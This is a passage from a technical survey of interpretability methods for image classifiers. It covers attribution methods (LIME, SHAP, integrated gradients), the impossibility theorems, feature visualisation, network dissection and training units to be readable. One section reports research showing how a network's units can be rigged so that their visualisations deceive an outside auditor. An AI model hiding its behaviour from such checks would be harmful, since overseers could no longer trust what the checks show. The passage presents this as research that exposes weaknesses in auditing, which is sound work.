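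That condition can make the effects measured by occlusion add up to less or more than the score. Suppose a photograph shows two horses, and either one is enough for the network to recognise a horse. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the corresponding horse is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and let the score be $\max(a, b)$. Hiding only one horse leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both horses zero, even though hiding both would reduce the score to 0. If the score is instead $\min(a, b)$, the network needs both parts at once, such as a wheel and a frame to recognise a bicycle. Hiding either part lowers the score by 1, so the two effects add up to twice the score.

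Later methods hide regions in combination. They differ in which combinations they try and in how they turn the scores into a map.

### LIME and its local line

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works on any classifier and involves four steps:

1. A standard segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
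2. LIME makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the classifier on all of them.
3. It gives each copy $z$ a weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. It fits a linear function to the scores, with one coefficient per superpixel, so that the weighted squared error is as small as possible. The coefficients are the map.

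LIME keeps its explanations readable by limiting how many superpixels can have a nonzero coefficient. Ribeiro and colleagues set the limit at ten for photographs. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large convolutional network of the time, took about ten minutes.

In the two-horse example there are four possible copies, with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the best linear fit has a coefficient of 0.5 for each horse and a constant of 0.25. This is more sensible than occlusion's two zeros, but the fitted function gives the original photograph a score of 1.25 instead of 1. The coefficients also depend on the weights, so the choice of $\sigma$ can determine whether the horses appear on the map. The copy with both horses hidden is the least like the original, and as its weight shrinks, both coefficients fall towards zero, as in occlusion.

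Ribeiro and colleagues mention two other limits. No set of superpixels can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the cue is spread across the whole image. And if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the photograph, no linear fit will be faithful, although the user can measure how badly the line fits the sampled copies. They considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues instead that fitting the line involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

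### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper on game theory, divides a group's earnings among its members. For a photograph, a region's Shapley value is the change in the classifier's score when that region is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the regions one at a time. In the two-horse example, whichever horse appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each horse comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets one half.

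With $M$ regions, and $v(S)$ for the score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible, the value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that Shapley values are the right way to assign credit. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, all describe a prediction as a sum of contributions, and they set three requirements for such a sum. It must equal the model's output for the input (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's share must not fall (consistency). Only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME's total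 of 1.25 in the example violates local accuracy.

Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. Their version, Kernel SHAP, also forces the linear model to match the classifier's output exactly when every region is visible and when none is. With four regions, it gives a weight of 0.25 to each copy with one or three regions visible and 0.125 to each copy with two, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Kernel SHAP still has to sample copies, since 50 superpixels allow about $10^{15}$ combinations.

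The uniqueness result holds only for a given definition of $v(S)$. Because a network needs a complete image as input, that definition must specify how to handle the hidden pixels. Sarpong and Commey consider this choice often the most consequential in Shapley-based attribution. One option is to replace the hidden pixels with values from a baseline. Another, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), is to average the model's output over the values the hidden features are likely to have, given the visible ones. The two options agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels aren't.

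The second option can give credit to pixels that the model doesn't use. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in the data, and the classifier uses only the first. Seeing either pixel reveals the value of the other, so the expected output is the same whichever one is visible. The unused pixel therefore gets half the credit, by the same arithmetic as for the two horses. Replacing hidden pixels with baseline values avoids this error, but it runs the network on combinations of pixels that may be unlike anything in its training data.

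### Learned masks, random masks and subset search

In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* proposed searching for a single mask instead of scoring every region. The method blurs part of the photograph and optimises the blurred area so that a small, smooth mask lowers the class score as much as possible. This finds regions that matter together, such as the two horses, where only a mask that blurs both would lower the score. But the optimiser needs gradients, and it might find an oddly shaped mask that disrupts the network without hiding the evidence, which is one reason for preferring smooth masks.

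RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published in 2018, needs only the network's scores. It masks a photograph in thousands of random ways and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which it was visible. If the two-horse photograph also had a patch of sky, and each of the three regions were independently visible half the time, the average score would be 1 when a given horse was visible. It would be 0.75 when the sky was visible, because at least one horse would be visible in three quarters of those copies. The sky has no effect on the network and still gets 0.75, so a RISE map ranks regions but does not measure their contributions. Subtracting the overall average of 0.75 would fix the problem in this example.

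Subset search ranks image regions directly. A greedy search tests every region, keeps the most useful one, then repeatedly adds the remaining region that is most useful together with those already kept. A set of regions is useful if the score recovers when only those regions are visible and drops when only they are hidden. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of regions, because each step tests all the remaining ones again.

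Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, reduce this computation by searching in phases. Each phase tests all the remaining regions once and accepts the best. It then compares the other regions' gains with the winner's, drops those with very small gains, leaves middling ones for the next phase, and retests only the strongest, in a window of 16 at a time. Gu and colleagues prove that the result is nearly as good as greedy search's if the regions form a limited number of meaningful blocks and the first region added from each block provides most of that block's evidence. They also prove that the usual guarantee for greedy search, which requires diminishing returns, can't apply to this way of scoring a set except in trivial cases.

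They tested the method on 5,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match pictures with text, had classified correctly. PhaseWin averaged 872 model runs per photograph, compared with 1,736 for greedy search and 5,000 for RISE. On the insertion score, which is the average class probability as regions return in ranked order, PhaseWin got 0.799, greedy search 0.824, RISE 0.636 and the plain gradient 0.440.

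The saving in computation is clear, but the lead over other kinds of method is less impressive than it looks, because the search maximises almost the same quantity that the insertion score measures. The paper also reports μ-fidelity, which tests whether hiding random parts of the picture lowers the score in proportion to their attribution. The plain gradient scored 0.188 on this measure, slightly better than greedy search (0.174) and PhaseWin (0.172). Greedy search was marginally ahead of the gradient on a convolutional version of CLIP.

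### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, doubted that experiments could settle which method is best. If hiding highly ranked pixels doesn't lower the score, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving strangely, or the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data. They couldn't think of an experiment that separated these causes. So they started with axioms, properties that any attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

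Sensitivity is the axiom that the plain gradient breaks. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Their counterexample has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output to 0. This saturation contributes to noisy gradient maps.

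Integrated gradients solves the problem by collecting gradients along the way. It starts at the baseline image $x'$, fades in the photograph $x$ in a straight line, and adds up the gradient at every point:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

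Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which is usually accurate to within 5%. The user can check this by comparing the attributions' total with $f(x) - f(x')$.

Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that always give the same output. Gradients satisfy it automatically, but layer-wise relevance propagation does not. Take a network that simply outputs $x_1$, and another that computes

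$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

The two networks compute the same function when pixel values are zero or more. With both inputs at 1, the relevance rule that follows only positive contributions ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) assigns all the relevance to $x_1$ in the first network. In the second, it sends all the relevance through the first ReLU, which splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. So $x_2$ gets half the relevance even though it has no effect on the output. This is a serious fault for someone who wants to know which pixels matter, but perhaps less so for someone who wants to know how a particular network does its calculation.

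Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to parts of the argument, and repairs it with other sets of axioms. One of these sets also requires that rescaling an input not change its attribution. The paper also points out that integrated gradients is undefined for $\max(a, b)$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, because the two inputs are equal at every point on the straight path between them, and the function has no partial derivatives where its inputs are equal.

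Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign one half to each input, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

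### What counts as absent

Integrated gradients is as sensitive to the baseline as other attribution methods. In the ReLU example, baselines of 0, 0.5 and 1 give attributions of 1, 0.5 and 0.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and no trace of any object, and they generally use a black image. The second condition is needed because a picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was zero. With that picture as the baseline, the map would contain traces of the microscope. They note that random noise would also work, but black may give cleaner maps.

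A black baseline gives zero attribution to any pixel that is already black, whatever the network does with it, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. In a photograph of a black horse on snow, the darkest parts of the horse would be missing from the map, and with a white baseline the brightest snow would be missing instead. The same choice arises in occlusion, LIME and learned masks, which fill hidden regions with grey or blur. The network may still recognise a blurred horse, and a grey square adds four sharp edges that were not in the photograph.

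### The impossibility theorems

Completeness is attractive because it accounts for the whole output. However, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) that it can also make attributions useless for some of the questions people ask most often, such as whether the classifier reacts to a watermark or whether the score would rise if a feature increased. Both questions concern the model's behaviour near the input $x$.

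Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify.
2. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest. A black baseline usually does.
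3. The possible models are rich enough to combine any behaviour near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Now take any two behaviours near $x$, such as "ignores the watermark" and "reacts to it", and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone. Call the rule's sensitivity the lowest probability with which it flags a model that reacts, and its specificity the lowest probability with which it clears a model that doesn't. Then

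$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A rule guaranteed to catch at least 90% of reacting models of every kind will clear some harmless models at most 10% of the time. Flagging models at random with probability 0.9 does equally well.

The idea behind the proof can be shown with one pixel. Suppose its value is 0.8, the baseline is 0, and we want to know how a model behaves between 0.7 and 0.9. In this range, one model outputs a constant 0.5, a second rises steeply through 0.5 at 0.8, and a third falls steeply through the same point. Below 0.7, each model's output follows a straight line from 0 at the baseline. Completeness forces the attribution to be $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ for all three models, so it contains no information about the slope at 0.8. With many pixels, one can choose models that depend only on the pixel in question, and linearity and completeness again fix its attribution.

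The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that failures are also common in very simple models. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested attributions against the effect of changing single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing almost everywhere. On some tables of numerical data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better.

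On the three image datasets, however, all five methods were close to guessing. This is limited evidence against saliency maps, because the experiment examined ten individual pixels per picture. Changing a single pixel rarely changes the label, and people usually look at a map for regions. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, but the experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises with them.

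The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, doesn't help with questions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Complete attributions are still useful for dividing up the difference between the model's outputs on the photograph and on the baseline. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to a pixel matters. The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, so it does not apply to occlusion, RISE or learned masks, but nobody has established mathematically when those can be trusted.

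### Starting from the question

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define the task first and then choose a method that addresses it directly. To test whether a classifier reacts to a watermark, one can change the watermark many times and run the classifier on each version. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In one example, a single pixel can change by up to 5%, a reaction means the output changes by at least 1%, and the output never changes faster than the pixel. By their formula, five random changes would then detect a reaction with a probability of about 92%. For a watermark of ten pixels, a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this brute-force approach isn't practical for a large region without further assumptions.

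Another option is to assign credit to groups of features instead of individual ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score groups. It criticises the earlier theorems for offering no clear way forward. That seems a little harsh given the brute-force test, but groups are a natural unit for photographs, where a single pixel means very little.

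Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and a version of sensitivity must give roughly the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. Such methods may therefore share the known faults of that product, including a tendency to trace edges. The proof is not very informative for image networks, because its bound on the remainder grows with the number of pixels and with the curvature, and a ReLU network has sharp kinks. However, they cite earlier experiments in which common methods behaved this way on deep ReLU networks.

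They keep only linearity and build the rest from the simplest possible model, one that outputs 1 when the input lies inside a box and 0 outside it. A feature earns credit if its value lies within the box's range for that feature, and it earns more if the box is wide in the other directions, since its own condition is then the hard one to meet. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of such boxes, so its attribution is the sum of theirs. For two features between 0 and 1, the result is

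$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\,dy$$

Each feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies. For $\max(a, b)$ at $(1, 1)$, both features score 1, so the scores add up to twice the output. For a model that outputs $x_1$, $x_2$ scores 0.5 even though the output doesn't depend on it, much as the sky got 0.75 from RISE.

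Other rules for crediting the boxes lead to other methods, including several existing ones. With the framework, researchers can see the starting assumption and choose it with a particular test in mind. But they still have to choose it, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau defend their own rule for the boxes mainly by calling it natural, as Sundararajan and colleagues did with the black image.

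## Pictures of learned features and training aimed at single units, from 2017

A saliency map shows only where in a photograph the evidence lies, even if better axioms make it more accurate. Fel considers whether maps reveal too little for this reason, and turns to methods that explain what a model has found in those places. Many researchers have studied single units, hoping that each one responds to something a person can name. Some units do, but others respond to odd mixtures, so several groups have changed the training to get more units that people can interpret.

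### Drawing what excites a unit

The simplest way to study a unit is to collect the photographs that activate it most. Feature visualisation creates an image for the purpose instead. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed the version that most later tests use. It needs the same backward pass as the input gradient, but starts from a unit's activation $a$ instead of a class score:

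1. Begin with an image $x$ of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute how quickly $a$ changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, with $\eta$ as the step size:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

4. Repeat. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps.

The target can be one neuron at one position, a whole channel or a class logit. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from logits than from probabilities, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to suppress the other classes. In the earlier softmax example, lowering the cow logit raises the horse probability but adds nothing horse-like to the picture.

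Without constraints, the procedure produces fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. These patterns seem to be related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that change a classifier's output. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why the patterns form, but they suspect pooling layers and filters that skip positions, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

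A recognisable picture of a learned feature needs a regulariser, a rule that favours some images over others. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at every step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. A third restricts the search to images that are realistic according to a separate generative model. This gives the most photographic results, but it may be unclear whether a detail came from the classifier or the generator. Olah and colleagues relied mainly on the second kind. They also described the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which reduced fine patterns.

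Visualisation can separate what causes a unit to respond from what accompanies the cause. If a unit detects grass, the photographs that activate it most might all contain horses, while an image generated to activate it would need only the grass. But a single generated image can mislead. One unit's visualisation resembled the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several different images for that unit, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which no single description fits. Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

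### Matching units with labelled concepts

Someone still has to look at each visualisation and decide what it depicts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement. They combined several labelled collections into one dataset, Broden, which marks objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They then scored each unit on how well it outlined each of these concepts.

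For unit $k$, the method finds the activation level that only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset exceed. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the photograph and keeps the region $M_k$ above that level. With $L_c$ for the region that carries the label $c$, the overlap score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

where the sums run over the images. A unit counts as a detector for its best concept if the score is above 0.04. This is a lenient threshold. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, the horses cover 3,000 and the two regions share 200, the score is 200/3,800, or about 0.053, and the unit is a horse detector. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

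Crowd workers checked the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For these, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. A unit can therefore fail the test merely because its concept isn't in the dataset.

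Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are more meaningful than random combinations of units. A 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues had found no difference. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256-dimensional space of the last convolutional layer, which turned every unit into a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

Two units are enough to show why this matters. Suppose one has activation $w$ for wheels and the other $g$ for grass. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

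$$\frac{w+g}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{g-w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Neither new unit stands for one thing, but the next layer can recover $w$ and $g$ by adding and subtracting, so the network can classify exactly as before. Accuracy is therefore not evidence that units are readable. The result also shows that ordinary training favours readable units to some extent, since otherwise the rotation would not have made them less readable. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, again found units more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes.

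Starting from different random weights made little difference, but removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations to a standard mean and spread, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training.

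The training task also affected a network's detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising the things in it. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. In a version of AlexNet modified to use average pooling, tripling the width of the last convolutional layer produced many more detectors but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Widening the layer further added few new concepts.

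### Asking people to predict a unit

A label or a picture is useful if it helps someone predict when the unit will respond. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people's ability to make such predictions in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly activated a feature map of GoogLeNet and one that did the opposite, and had to pick the activating one. The screen also showed reference images for the same feature map, either visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues or ordinary photographs from the extremes of the feature map's activation range.

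The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% that guessing would give. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between laypeople and people who knew about convolutional networks. With one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for visualisations and 73% for photographs.

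The visualisations were informative, but less so than photographs, a baseline that requires no optimisation. The comparison may have unfairly favoured photographs, since participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues chose this task because people want to know how a network handles real pictures, which seems reasonable. The test did not measure whether visualisations are better than photographs at separating a cause from what accompanies it.

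Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million labelled photographs, while others had first trained on 400 million pictures with captions. They had some reason to expect larger networks to do better, because a network with few units may have to store several features in the same unit, and one with more units could separate them. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 crowd workers on 767 randomly chosen units.

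Scale made almost no difference. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and slightly less often for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet. Photographs again helped people more than visualisations did in every network where the study tested both. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, made the visualisations of a ResNet-50 significantly more useful, but still much less useful than photographs.

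This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that deeper networks have more detectors, because the two studies measured different things. Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had a detector in the last convolutional layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues drew units at random from many layers and measured how well people understood them. A network can gain detectors without its typical unit becoming easier to understand, for instance by having more units.

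Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the photographs they judged came from the very top and bottom of each unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme photographs, starting from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were visualisations. How well people understood a unit in the easier test did not reliably predict how well they understood it in the harder one. People had mostly learned from the reference images what kinds of image activate a unit most strongly.

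### Visualisations that show something else

Someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They started from an existing feather unit $F$ and doughnut unit $D$, and trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. With a large constant $k$, the new unit's output is in essence

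$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(F - k(1-E)\bigr)$$

On a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualisation, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and the optimiser moves towards an image of a doughnut. The small classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to give every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer a false picture, which lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. A company could use such tricks to deceive an outside auditor.

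Most networks contain no trap of this kind, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet. They fed visualisations of each class back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a picture made to excite the "cat" output resembled real cats about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane did. A visualisation may not need the same edges and colours as a photograph, but some layers in the first two thirds respond to more complex patterns, and the mismatch is harder to justify there.

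They also prove that no picture of a unit's extremes can guarantee an understanding of the rest of its behaviour unless one already knows a great deal about the unit. An example with two pixels between 0 and 1 shows why:

$$f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

The units $f$ and $g$ each reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are 1 and their minimum of 0 when both pixels are 0, so a perfect visualisation is the same for each unit. But when the first pixel is 1 and the second is 0, $f$ outputs 0.9 and $g$ outputs 0.1.

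The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not rule out people beating chance, as they did in the experiments. It also fits the finding that their accuracy fell sharply when the photographs moved away from the extremes. The same argument applies to a unit's top photographs, which people can also manipulate. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas about a unit and other methods to confirm them.

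### Training units to be readable

If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce readable units, one can add the requirement to the loss. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted each filter in a late layer to respond to a single part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head, without anyone labelling the parts. For a feature map of $n$ by $n$ cells, they drew up $n^2$ templates, each describing an ideal map with a single peak at one position $\mu$. The value of a template at cell $(i,j)$ is

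$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{4d}{n},\, -1\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the cell to the peak and $\tau$ is a small constant. On a map 16 cells wide, activity less than four steps from the peak counts in favour of the match, and activity further away counts against it. One more template is negative everywhere and describes a filter that stays silent.

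The added loss is the negative of the mutual information between a filter's feature maps and the templates. This mutual information measures how clearly each map fits one template and no other. The training program assigns each filter to the category that activates it most, then pushes it towards a single activation peak on images of that category and no activation on images of other categories.

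Zhang and colleagues scored the result by measuring how often a filter's region overlapped with the animal part it matched best, using a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.04. These figures are for the six kinds of animal in the Pascal VOC Part dataset, with the ordinary network before the arrow and the modified one after it. The part scores come from networks that each recognised one kind of animal.

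| Network | Part score | Accuracy, one animal against the rest | Accuracy, all six animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 95.4% → 93.9% | – |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 96.8% → 94.2% | 81.9% → 88.0% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 97.7% → 95.5% | 78.2% → 86.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 98.7% → 95.4% | 89.7% → 91.6% |

The part scores improved a great deal, although the modified networks also apply a mask that suppresses activity away from the peak, which may account for some of the gain. VGG-16's error rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6% when recognising one animal, but accuracy improved when the task involved six. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make later learning easier, but they also gave the modified networks an extra convolutional layer, which might have helped by itself.

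The method makes the strong assumption, stated in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), that two categories do not share parts, so a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes need separate filters. Separate filters are manageable with six animals but look wasteful with hundreds of similar classes.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks benefit from units that prefer one class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others, its selectivity is

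$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted $\alpha$ times the average selectivity from the usual loss, so a positive $\alpha$ encouraged selective units and a negative $\alpha$ discouraged them.

Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the usual benchmark, by more than 2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a ResNet20 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity, even a little, significantly lowered accuracy in every network tested. Selectivity also declined in combinations of units, so the networks had not merely moved it there, as a rotation would.

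This is hard to reconcile with the gains Zhang and colleagues reported, since their loss also rewards filters for responding to one category. However, their networks had the extra layer and started from weights already trained on 1.2 million images, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Class selectivity is also a narrow measure of how readable a unit is. A CIFAR-10 unit that responded equally to fur on cats, dogs, deer and horses, and to nothing else, would have a selectivity of only 0.5, even though people could easily name what it detects. The penalty experiment shows that networks mostly don't need class-specific units for accuracy, but it leaves open whether they need units that people can name.

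Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, took advantage of the fact that a layer can be rotated without losing information. Their module replaces a batch normalisation layer. It first whitens the activations, which means that it centres them, gives every axis the same spread and removes the correlations between axes. It then rotates the axes towards concepts that a person has chosen, using a set of example images $X_j$ for each concept $j$. With $\psi(x)$ for the whitened activations of image $x$ and $q_j$ for the new axis, the rotation maximises

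$$\sum_{j} \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X_j} \; q_j^T \psi(x)$$

while keeping all the axes at right angles. The concepts need not be classes, and their example images can come from a different dataset.

Whitening matters because directions can mislead without it. If all of a layer's activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, the average activations for "bed" and "aeroplane" point almost the same way, however different the two are. Bau and colleagues attributed the loss of detectors under batch normalisation to a similar kind of rescaling. Concept whitening leaves the network the same freedom to rotate, but uses the examples to choose the rotation.

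Chen and colleagues report accuracy on par with the original networks on large datasets, after at most one further pass through the training data. Any loss of accuracy is therefore much smaller than the single-animal losses in the table. The module also imposes fewer constraints, since it names only as many axes as there are chosen concepts and, unlike the later concept bottleneck models, doesn't force the label to depend on them. Each axis is named for the concept it is trained to represent, but it may respond to something else. In an early layer, the "aeroplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and the "bed" axis to warm colours. Chen and colleagues see this as a way of discovering what a layer uses in place of a concept it can't yet represent, but someone who reads only the names would be misled.

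### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher can also leave the classifier alone and look for more readable directions in its activations. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on one layer of the first. It turns the layer's activations $a$ into a longer list $z$, in which most entries should be zero, and then tries to rebuild $a$ from the list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 a + b_1), \qquad \hat{a} = W_2 z + b_2$$

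In a common version, training minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it favours short descriptions. If a layer contains the rotated wheel and grass units, a photograph with a wheel and no grass activates both of them. An autoencoder that has learned one entry for wheels and another for grass can describe the photograph with a single number, and the penalty rewards it for doing so. Because $z$ can be longer than $a$, it can also separate features that share a unit for lack of space.

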